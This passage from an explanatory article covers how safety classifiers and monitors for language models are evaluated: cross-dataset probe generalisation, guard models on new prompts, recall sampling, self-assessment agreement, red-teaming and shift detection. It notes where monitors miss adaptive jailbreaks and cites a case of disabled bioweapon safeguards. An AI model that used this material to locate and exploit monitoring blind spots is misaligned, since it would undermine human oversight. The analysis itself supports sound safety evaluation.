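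| Monitored model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, one dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Cross-validation overstates the AUC on unseen datasets by 0.08 to 0.17. For Llama, the AUC falls from 0.996 in cross-validation to 0.912 on unseen datasets, which raises the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 0.4% to 8.8%. Under the equal-spread formula, recall at a 1% false-positive rate would fall from 92% to 34%. The official test sets that come with six of the datasets have the same problem. The AUC on them was 0.997 because their prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts.

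The average hides large differences between datasets. The Llama probe's accuracy on one mixed collection of prompt injections fell from 94.5% on the official test set to 69.1% when the collection was left out of its training data. On another collection, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. The probe caught 91% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but 43% of those in HarmBench. It wrongly flagged 0.4% of the instructions in Dolly, a set written by a software company's staff, but 17% of the Enron emails. Results also depended on the monitored model. In one dataset, the probe on Llama caught 99% of the attacks, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

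The main reason to suspect a shortcut is that six of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious and five are entirely harmless, so a classifier can label those prompts correctly just by recognizing which dataset they came from. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify a prompt's dataset, and it was right 89.1% of the time from Llama's final-layer activations and 96.6% of the time from a more detailed representation of an earlier layer. Based on the dataset sizes in the paper, scoring each prompt only by its dataset's share of malicious prompts would give an AUC of 0.97, well above what the real probes achieve on unseen datasets.

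Fomin looked for the shortcuts themselves using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text. Ideally each feature stands for one concept. Let w_j be the weight of feature j in a classifier trained on everything, and w_j^(−i) its weight when dataset i is left out. The feature's retention is

r_j = min over i of w_j^(−i)/w_j

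Retention is near 1 when a feature is useful whichever dataset is left out, and near or below 0 when its usefulness depends on one particular dataset. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% had a retention of 0.5 or less for Llama and 44% did for Gemma. The 0.5 cutoff is arbitrary, and moving it from 0.3 to 0.7 raises Llama's share from 14% to 56%. Some of the low-retention features were much more active on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so they would have looked like real signs of an attack to anyone who didn't try leaving datasets out.

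It is less clear whether these features cause the gap, and Fomin doesn't claim that they do. Removing all 14 from the Llama classifier changed its AUC by only 0.001, because other features carry the same information. Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best predict the dataset lowered accuracy on unseen datasets by 1.75 percentage points, while removing random directions had almost no effect. So the signals that identify the dataset and those that identify malice seem to overlap, which would explain why seven standard techniques for improving generalization failed to close the gap.

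Single-label datasets don't fully explain the gap, because accuracy still differed by an average of 12.5 points on the five datasets that have a real mixture of malicious and harmless prompts. Part of the fall in AUC may come from how it was calculated. The AUC for unseen datasets pools the scores of 17 classifiers, each trained without one dataset, and a score of 0.7 from one may not mean the same as 0.7 from another. That would put some pairs of prompts in the wrong order even if every classifier ranked its own dataset well.

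Leaving out a dataset can also be too easy a test if a similar dataset stays in the training data. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, recall on their harmful requests fell from 71% to 45%. Real traffic could closely resemble one of the public datasets or none of them, so the result for unseen datasets doesn't predict how well a classifier will do in any particular product. It is still a much better guide than 0.996, and with linear probes the test takes only minutes per dataset.

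### A guard on newly written prompts

Outsiders rarely know what data published guard models were trained on. If the data included prompts from a public benchmark, a guard may do better on those prompts than on new ones. For example, *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports that the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was 91.0% on 1,300 public prompts and 33.8% on 145 new ones, a gap of 57 points. This result is often misquoted as a fall from 85.3%, which is the model's accuracy on all 1,445 prompts.

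However, comparing accuracy on the two sets is unfair, because about 62% of the public prompts are harmful, compared with 93% of the new ones. A guard that allows almost every prompt will be more accurate on the public set simply because more of those prompts are harmless. Recall avoids this problem because it counts only harmful prompts. The published totals are enough to calculate it if each guard correctly allowed all ten harmless prompts in the new set.

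| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91% | 34% | 91% | 29% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 51% | 25% | 22% | 19% |

Qwen3Guard's recall drops as much as its accuracy. Most of the apparent drop for Llama Guard 3 comes from the mix of labels, and the guard missed most of the harmful prompts in both sets. Young's conclusion that every guard does substantially worse on new prompts therefore needs to be checked for each guard.

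Qwen3Guard's result could have several causes. Young suggests that its training data may have included the public prompts but acknowledges that the study can't prove this. The new prompts are also less explicit than the public ones, so they would probably be harder for a guard that had seen neither. Policy may also play a part, since one of the paper's examples of a new prompt is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and many operators would want a chatbot to answer it. With only 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, which is small next to the 57-point gap. But Young wrote the prompts with an idea of what guards would miss, so 34% isn't an estimate of Qwen3Guard's accuracy on real traffic.

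Young recommends judging guards mainly by how little their performance drops on new prompts, but that can also be misleading. The guard with the smallest drop, an older version of Granite Guardian, went from 56% to 50%, and it correctly allowed only 66% of the harmless prompts. It did better than Qwen3Guard on the new prompts, but an operator would be unlikely to choose it just because its score was poor to begin with and dropped only slightly.

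### When the monitored model changes

A probe's inputs can shift even if users send the same texts, because the probe reads another model's activations, which change when the developer updates that model. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated such a change in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They turned 10,000 comments from news websites, half of them toxic, into embeddings, each a list of about 900 to 1,000 numbers from inside a small Qwen model. They scaled every embedding to length 1 and trained a linear classifier on 70% of them. They then altered the test embeddings without retraining the classifier.

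Adding random noise to each number representing a text lowered the AUC from about 0.85 to 0.50, no better than guessing. The classifier's average confidence fell much less, from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72% of its errors with confidence above 0.8. This happens because noise can push a text far onto the wrong side of the classifier's dividing line, and a linear classifier is confident about any text far from the line. An operator who watched only the average confidence might not notice that the classifier had stopped working.

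This is a good argument against relying on confidence but weak evidence about model updates. The paper describes the change as tiny, a rotation of about 1 degree. By its formula, though, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions, so its total length is about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6. That is 60% of the embedding's length and rotates the embedding by about 31 degrees.

Adding independent noise to embeddings is also an unrealistic way to simulate a model update. The noise destroys information and can move almost identical comments far apart. A real update changes the embeddings systematically, so the same comment always gets the same new embedding. The new embeddings may still contain the information about toxicity in a different form, in which case retraining the classifier on them would restore its AUC. Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining after every update, but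 their experiment doesn't test whether this works.

They also added the same small vector to every embedding, which is more like a systematic change, and report that the AUC again fell to about 0.5. The published formulas don't explain this result. Such a change moves all of a linear classifier's scores by almost the same amount, which would ruin the threshold but leave the order of the scores, and therefore the AUC, nearly unchanged.

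According to an appendix to the paper, real updates may behave differently, and the size of the changes in production models is an open question. A simple, direct test would be to run the same labelled comments through two successive versions of a model and apply the old classifier to both. The size of the loss from a typical update will remain unknown until someone publishes such results for many models. A developer can run this test on its own models before each release, which would also show whether the old threshold still gives an acceptable false-positive rate.

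Classifiers that read only text avoid this problem, because their weights stay the same when the monitored model changes. But if they classify the model's answers, the text they read still shifts after an update, since the new model may phrase its answers differently, write longer ones or make different mistakes. The test set then has to include answers from the new model.

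## Measuring a classifier on live traffic

Precision is easy to measure on live traffic, because reviewers only have to read a sample of the flagged conversations and count the harmful ones. Recall is harder, because it also depends on how many harmful conversations the classifier missed. Reviewers don't normally read unflagged conversations, and there are far too many to read them all.

### Sampling the unflagged conversations

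Suppose a classifier flags 5,000 out of a million conversations. Reviewers read a random sample of 500 flagged conversations and find that 200 are harmful. Precision is therefore about 40%, with a 95% interval from 36% to 44%, and the classifier flagged about 2,000 harmful conversations.

The reviewers then read 2,000 of the 995,000 unflagged conversations and find one that is harmful. At that rate, there are about 498 among all the unflagged ones, so

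estimated recall = 2,000/(2,000 + 498) ≈ 80%

This estimate depends on a single conversation. Finding no harmful conversations would have made it 100%, and finding two would have made it 67%. One harmful conversation in 2,000 gives a 95% interval for the rate of harm of about 0.0013% to 0.28%, or 13 to 2,770 missed conversations, so recall could be anywhere from 42% to 99%.

The next table shows how the interval narrows if reviewers read more unflagged conversations and keep finding harm at the same rate. The table leaves out the smaller uncertainty in the number of harmful conversations the classifier caught.

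| Unflagged conversations read | Harmful ones found | Estimated recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 80% | 42–99% |
| 20,000 | 10 | 80% | 69–89% |
| 200,000 | 100 | 80% | 77–83% |

At a minute per conversation, 20,000 reviews would take one full-time reviewer about two months.

Reviewers' mistakes also matter more in the unflagged sample than in the flagged one, because almost every unflagged conversation is harmless. A reviewer who wrongly marks 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations as harmful will add about two false finds to the one real find in the sample of 2,000, which lowers estimated recall from 80% to 57%. A second reviewer can check these few finds quickly, but won't catch harmful conversations that the first reviewer missed.

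An operator might save work by sampling more heavily from conversations that almost got a flag, but this gives a good count only of the harmful conversations near the threshold. It doesn't give a good count of those the classifier confidently scores as harmless, which may well include successful new jailbreaks. Suppose 50,000 of the unflagged conversations have middling scores and the other 945,000 have low ones. Reviewers read 1,000 from each group and find nine harmful conversations in the first and none in the second. The first group then contains about 450 misses. But finding none in 1,000 is compatible with a rate of up to about 3 in 1,000, so the second group could contain as many as 2,835 more, and recall could be as low as 38%.

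### What a flag rate reveals

The share of live traffic that a classifier flags is much easier to measure because it requires no labels. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first classifiers trained on synthetic examples of permitted and forbidden content. An improved version raised the refusal rate on Claude.ai production traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 additional refusals per million queries.

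Anthropic tested the successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, in a shadow deployment, where a classifier scores live traffic without acting on the results. From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, it flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

With prevalence π, recall R and false-positive rate F, the flag rate is

f = πR + (1 − π)F

The first term can't be negative, so F is at most f/(1 − π), which is almost the same as f when harm is rare. The successor's false-positive rate was therefore no more than about 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for a wider audience, describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries. That would be accurate only if almost all the flags were false positives. If half the flags were correct, the false-positive rate would be 0.025%. The flag rate alone doesn't determine precision, and it gives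 no estimate of recall.

The flag rate can also be low on average but high for some users. The researchers found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate text classifiers did. If 1 query in 1,000 were about advanced chemistry and all the flags were on those queries, the overall rate would still be 0.05%, but half of the chemists' queries would be refused.

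The paper gives live refusal rates for four systems, along with the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to get forbidden answers.

| System | Refusal rate on live traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate checks of prompt and answer | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier for prompt and answer together | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
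| Final system, with a probe as first stage | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

These rates suggest a smaller improvement than Anthropic's summary does. The summary reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from an earlier paper that tested a different system and model over a different period. The final system's refusal rate is only about a third lower than that of the researchers' own version of the older design.

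The table also offers a rare check on whether a threshold set on a public dataset carries over to live traffic. For the first two systems, the researchers set thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. On live traffic, those systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. The WildChat rate was too high both times, but by less than a factor of three. The two live rates also differed almost twofold, so an operator with a strict limit on false alarms would still need to adjust the threshold after launch.

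The researchers relied on red-teaming to find missed attacks. In about 198,000 attempts on the final system, testers found one high-risk vulnerability, an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. This doesn't mean the miss rate is 1 in 198,000, because testers make many failed attempts while developing an attack and can reuse one that works. The result also depends on who the testers are. Nobody in the bounty programme found an attack on the two-stage cascade that got fully detailed answers to all the questions, but experts outside the programme did, with much effort and automated tools.

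### Agreement with a stronger classifier

If people can't read enough unflagged conversations, an operator can run a more capable classifier on them instead. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, used such a classifier to evaluate a monitoring method at Anthropic. After each answer, the method adds a short instruction asking Claude to report whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. This takes little extra compute because Claude has already processed the conversation.

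On Claude Fable 5, at a 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger, prompted classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The 78% measures agreement between the two classifiers, not recall, although 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), a Chinese news article, presents it as the share of potential violations that the system catches.

The difference can be large in either direction. Suppose the stronger classifier flags 600 of 1,000 harmful conversations and wrongly flags 200 harmless ones. The table shows two ways self-assessment could flag 78% of those 800 conversations.

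| Conversations flagged by self-assessment | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Of 600 harmful ones that the stronger classifier flags | 504 | 570 |
| Of 200 harmless ones that the stronger classifier flags | 120 | 54 |
| Of 400 harmful ones that the stronger classifier misses | 100 | 300 |
| Agreement | 624/800 = 78% | 624/800 = 78% |
| Recall | 604/1,000 = 60% | 870/1,000 = 87% |

Agreement would be a fair estimate of recall if all the stronger classifier's flags were correct and the two systems missed harmful conversations independently. Ecologists make a similar assumption when they estimate a population from the share of marked animals in a second catch. The classifiers' misses are probably not independent, because both systems find obvious cases easy and subtle ones hard, so agreement would be higher than recall.

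The way self-assessment was trained makes shared errors more likely. According to 凤凰网, Claude learned from example assessments written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and later training rewarded Claude for giving priorities close to that model's. If the same model or a similar one supplied the test labels, copying that model's mistakes would raise the self-assessment score.

The 1% false-positive rate may have a similar problem. If the stronger classifier also determines which conversations count as harmless, a harmful conversation that only self-assessment flags is counted as a false positive. Such cases may well exist, since Zhang, Xia and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. People could read a sample of the conversations on which the two systems disagree to learn which is usually right, but this sample would still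 leave out the harmful conversations that both miss.

If a 1% false-positive rate holds on live traffic, it produces about 10,000 false flags per million harmless conversations, too many to block automatically or read one by one. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic instead groups the flags by organization each night and sends accounts with several serious flags to its safety team. If a harmless account has 20 conversations in a day and false flags are independent, it has an 18% chance of at least one false flag but only a 0.1% chance of three or more. A security researcher who asks similar questions all day would have a much higher chance of reaching three.

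The article also explains why results from silent monitoring may not apply to blocking. When Anthropic tested self-assessment as a real-time block, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. An attacker who sees a block can rephrase the request until it gets through, but silent monitoring doesn't show users which message was flagged. Before they start blocking, operators should therefore test the classifier against people who can see its decisions.

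### Two classifiers on the same uploads

Comparing the recall of two classifiers is much easier than measuring the recall of either. If both run on the same traffic, the unknown number of positives cancels:

recall of new/recall of old = positives caught by new/positives caught by old

Reviewers only need to label what the classifiers flagged.

In November 2026, OpenAI published a model card, a document on how a model was built and tested, for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material in images (OpenAI, 2026). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) summarizes the live comparison on images that users uploaded. OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. OpenAI also said that a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse.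 This follows from the first result, because finding the same number of abusive images among 52% as many flags multiplies precision by 1/0.52, or about 1.9.

The improvement would save reviewers a lot of work, but neither ratio gives the absolute precision or recall. Precision could have risen from 2% to 4% or from 40% to 77%. Equal recall could mean that both classifiers find nearly everything or that both miss half.

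*More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), a post by ROOST, which makes free safety tools, reports that OpenAI also explains in the card why precision on a held-out test set can be very different from precision on real traffic. Such a gap can arise simply because abusive images are rare in real uploads.

Companies that tried the classifier reported results that aren't directly comparable. Reviewers at fal, which hosts image and video models, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, which makes a video generator, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The fal figure covers only the highest scores, and the ban rate can understate precision because a company may decide against a ban even when a flag is correct. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings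 or animations. This figure is recall, which can't be measured by reviewing flags alone because it requires a collection of known cases.

Known cases also reveal differences in recall between groups. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the main signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. The classifier therefore missed abuse of Black children two and a half to four times as often. Reviewers of flagged images would not have found this gap, because they never see the missed images. The flagged images would also understate the share of abusive images that show Black children. If that share were 10% and recall for the rest were 87%, only 7% of the abusive images caught would show Black children.

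### Replaying past conversations

An operator can also replay stored conversations, which is a middle option between a fixed benchmark and a live test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists this approach as "deployment simulation", separately from static tests and alongside monitoring of training and internal use. In the version Williams and colleagues tested, a new model rewrites the last answer in each stored conversation and a grader labels the result.

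The same procedure can test a classifier before release. The operator runs the new classifier on the stored conversations, with either the original answers or new ones, and gets its flag rate on realistic traffic without affecting any users. If the old classifier scores these texts too, reviewers only have to label the ones where the two disagree.

Suppose the old classifier flags 500 of 100,000 stored conversations and the new one flags 400, with 300 in common. That leaves 200 that only the old classifier flags and 100 that only the new one flags. If reviewers find 20 harmful conversations among the 200 and 50 among the 100, the new classifier catches 30 more harmful conversations and raises 130 fewer false alarms. These 300 labels are enough to justify choosing the new classifier, even though neither classifier's recall is known.

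Replay removes much of the difference in topics, languages and lengths between a benchmark and production. But every user message after the first was a reply to the old model. If the new model would have asked a question or refused earlier, the rest of the conversation might have gone differently. Replacing only the last answer keeps the history consistent, but it can't show how a longer conversation with the new model would develop.

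Stored traffic includes users' attempts to get past the old classifier, and some of those users stopped when it blocked them. None of them were trying to get past the new classifier. Replaying this traffic through the new classifier can therefore forecast false alarms on ordinary traffic well but overstate recall against attackers who adapt. The forecast also gets worse as the stored traffic ages, especially after a new product brings in different users.

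### Detecting a shift without labels

An operator who has measured a classifier once still needs to know when the measurement is out of date. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tests a monitor that watches only the classifier's scores. It stores the first w scores as a reference and compares them with the latest w. Let F_ref(x) be the share of reference scores that are at most x, and F_w(x) the same share for the latest scores. The monitor computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two:

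D = max over x of |F_w(x) − F_ref(x)|

If 2% of the reference scores are above 0.5 and 30% of the latest ones are, D is at least 0.28. To set the alarm threshold, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts with no shift, recorded the largest D in each, and took the 97th percentile of those values.

The main experiment followed 500 harmless prompts with 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful requests, known jailbreaks or text in Singlish. Leong tested 800 configurations, combining four classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window lengths (100 and 200 scores) and 20 random seeds. A detection was valid only if the alarm came after the change and the monitor raised no alarm on a matching stream without a change. The monitor made valid detections in 694 configurations (86.8%). With a window of 100, the alarm came about 40 prompts after the change on average. The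 delay depended on the classifier, averaging 32 prompts for Singlish with a small fine-tuned classifier and 94 with Llama Guard 3.

These shifts were much larger than most operators would see, because the stream changed from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. Leong notes that the experiment measures detection of a change in scores, not of a loss in accuracy. If harmful texts rose from 0.1% to 1% of traffic and nothing else changed, D would move by at most 0.009. By the usual formula for comparing two samples, each window would need about 46,000 scores to distinguish a gap of that size from chance. An attack that the classifier scores as low as ordinary text may not move D at all.

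The monitor can also raise false alarms. In one of the five shifts, harmful passages were meant to appear inside long harmless texts, but the test software cut each text to 1,000 characters. In 200 of the 300 examples, the classifiers saw only harmless text, so an unfamiliar format caused the alarms there. On more varied traffic, the false-alarm rate rose 5.4-fold unless Leong reset the alarm threshold using representative examples.

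After an alarm, Leong's method also tries to adjust the classifier's decisions without new labels. It gives more weight to old labelled examples that resemble the new traffic, then recalculates the cutoff for abstaining. This failed for three of the four classifiers because the old and new texts were so easy to tell apart that every old example got the minimum weight. Compressing the texts' representations to 32 numbers helped on the one kind of shift where Leong measured its effect. But the old examples were all harmless and the new ones all counted as harmful, so the experiment is weak evidence about ordinary changes in traffic.

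A simpler adjustment is to move the threshold until the classifier again flags its usual share of traffic. This keeps the reviewers' workload constant, but it can miss many harmful conversations during a wave of attacks. If an operator always flags 5,000 conversations per million and the number of harmful ones rises to 10,000 per million, the operator can catch at most half of them. When an alarm goes off, it is safer to label a new sample of conversations before changing the threshold.

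### Hallucination detectors and real conversations

Recall is statistically easier to measure for hallucinations than for harm because hallucinations are more common. In the earlier hallucination example, 1 conversation in 10 contains a hallucination, and the classifier has 50% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. Out of a million conversations, it flags 59,000, of which 50,000 contain a hallucination, and misses another 50,000 that do. A sample of 2,000 unflagged conversations would contain about 106 of those misses. That gives a 95% interval for recall of about 46% to 55%, again ignoring uncertainty in the number caught. For the harm classifier, a sample of the same size gave an interval of 42% to 99%.

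Each label takes more work, however. A reviewer can often recognize a request for a weapon at a glance, but checking a long answer means looking up names, dates and citations, or reading the document the answer is supposed to summarize. If errors in those checks led reviewers to mark 5% of correct answers as hallucinated, the sample would seem to contain about 201 misses instead of 106, and estimated recall would fall from 50% to 35%.

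*OpenHalDet*, *PARALLAX* and the study of invented entities by Obeso and colleagues all test detectors on prepared questions or documents, so their AUCs don't measure performance on live conversations. OpenAI's factuality figures come closer, because a model with web access checked answers to real ChatGPT prompts, but they measure how often the chatbot makes errors. To measure the checker's accuracy, people would need to verify a sample of both the answers it passed and the ones it marked wrong.

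User complaints are a cheap source of labels, but they are biased toward errors that people notice, and a convincing invented citation may go unnoticed. A detector tested only on reported errors could get high recall by finding only the obvious ones.

### Privacy, secrecy and missing records

Measuring recall intrudes more on users' privacy than measuring precision, because reviewers have to read conversations that were never flagged. In the first example, 40% of the flagged conversations they read were harmful, compared with only one of the 2,000 unflagged ones. Using a language model as the reviewer means fewer people see these conversations, but the result then measures agreement between two systems that may miss the same cases.

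Developers can avoid training on private conversations, but their training data will be somewhat less realistic. Sharma and colleagues used text from outside contractors, instead of production traffic, for the harmless examples in their training data. The later paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, suggests that data more representative of production could produce better classifiers.

For some kinds of harm, the law restricts who can hold the test data. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* explains that some developers combine a nudity detector with an age estimator because possessing real abuse images is illegal in most cases. Such a system can miss images where the child's face is hidden, and safety engineers choosing a product typically can't find out which approach it uses. OpenAI tested on real cases through a partnership with the National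 Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which gave it controlled access to the data. Outside researchers can't simply download the same images to repeat the test.

Companies also have reasons not to publish their results. Rodriguez and colleagues mention fear of criticism or legal liability, since publishing a miss rate means admitting that some abuse goes undetected. ROOST describes a "tragedy of first movers", where legal constraints and the difficulty of testing discourage anyone from publishing first. OpenAI's card is the first for a classifier of this kind, so nobody can tell whether competing products have the same racial gap. Sharma and colleagues also left out some details of their method for security reasons.

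Sometimes the records needed for measurement don't exist. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use turned off the biological-weapons safeguards on the platforms where contractors rated Claude's answers. The setting disabled both blocking and logging, so no flags reached reviewers. About 50,000 people had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges. Such a gap lowers recall for the whole system without changing the classifier's score on any test. For example, if a tenth of harmful conversations bypass a classifier that catches 80% of those it checks, the system catches 72% of them overall.

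Most of these obstacles concern the texts, and an operator can publish counts without releasing the texts. In the first example, an outsider could calculate the 80% estimate and its wide interval from six numbers: 1,000,000 conversations, 5,000 flags, 200 harmful conversations in a sample of 500 flagged ones, and 1 harmful conversation in a sample of 2,000 unflagged ones.
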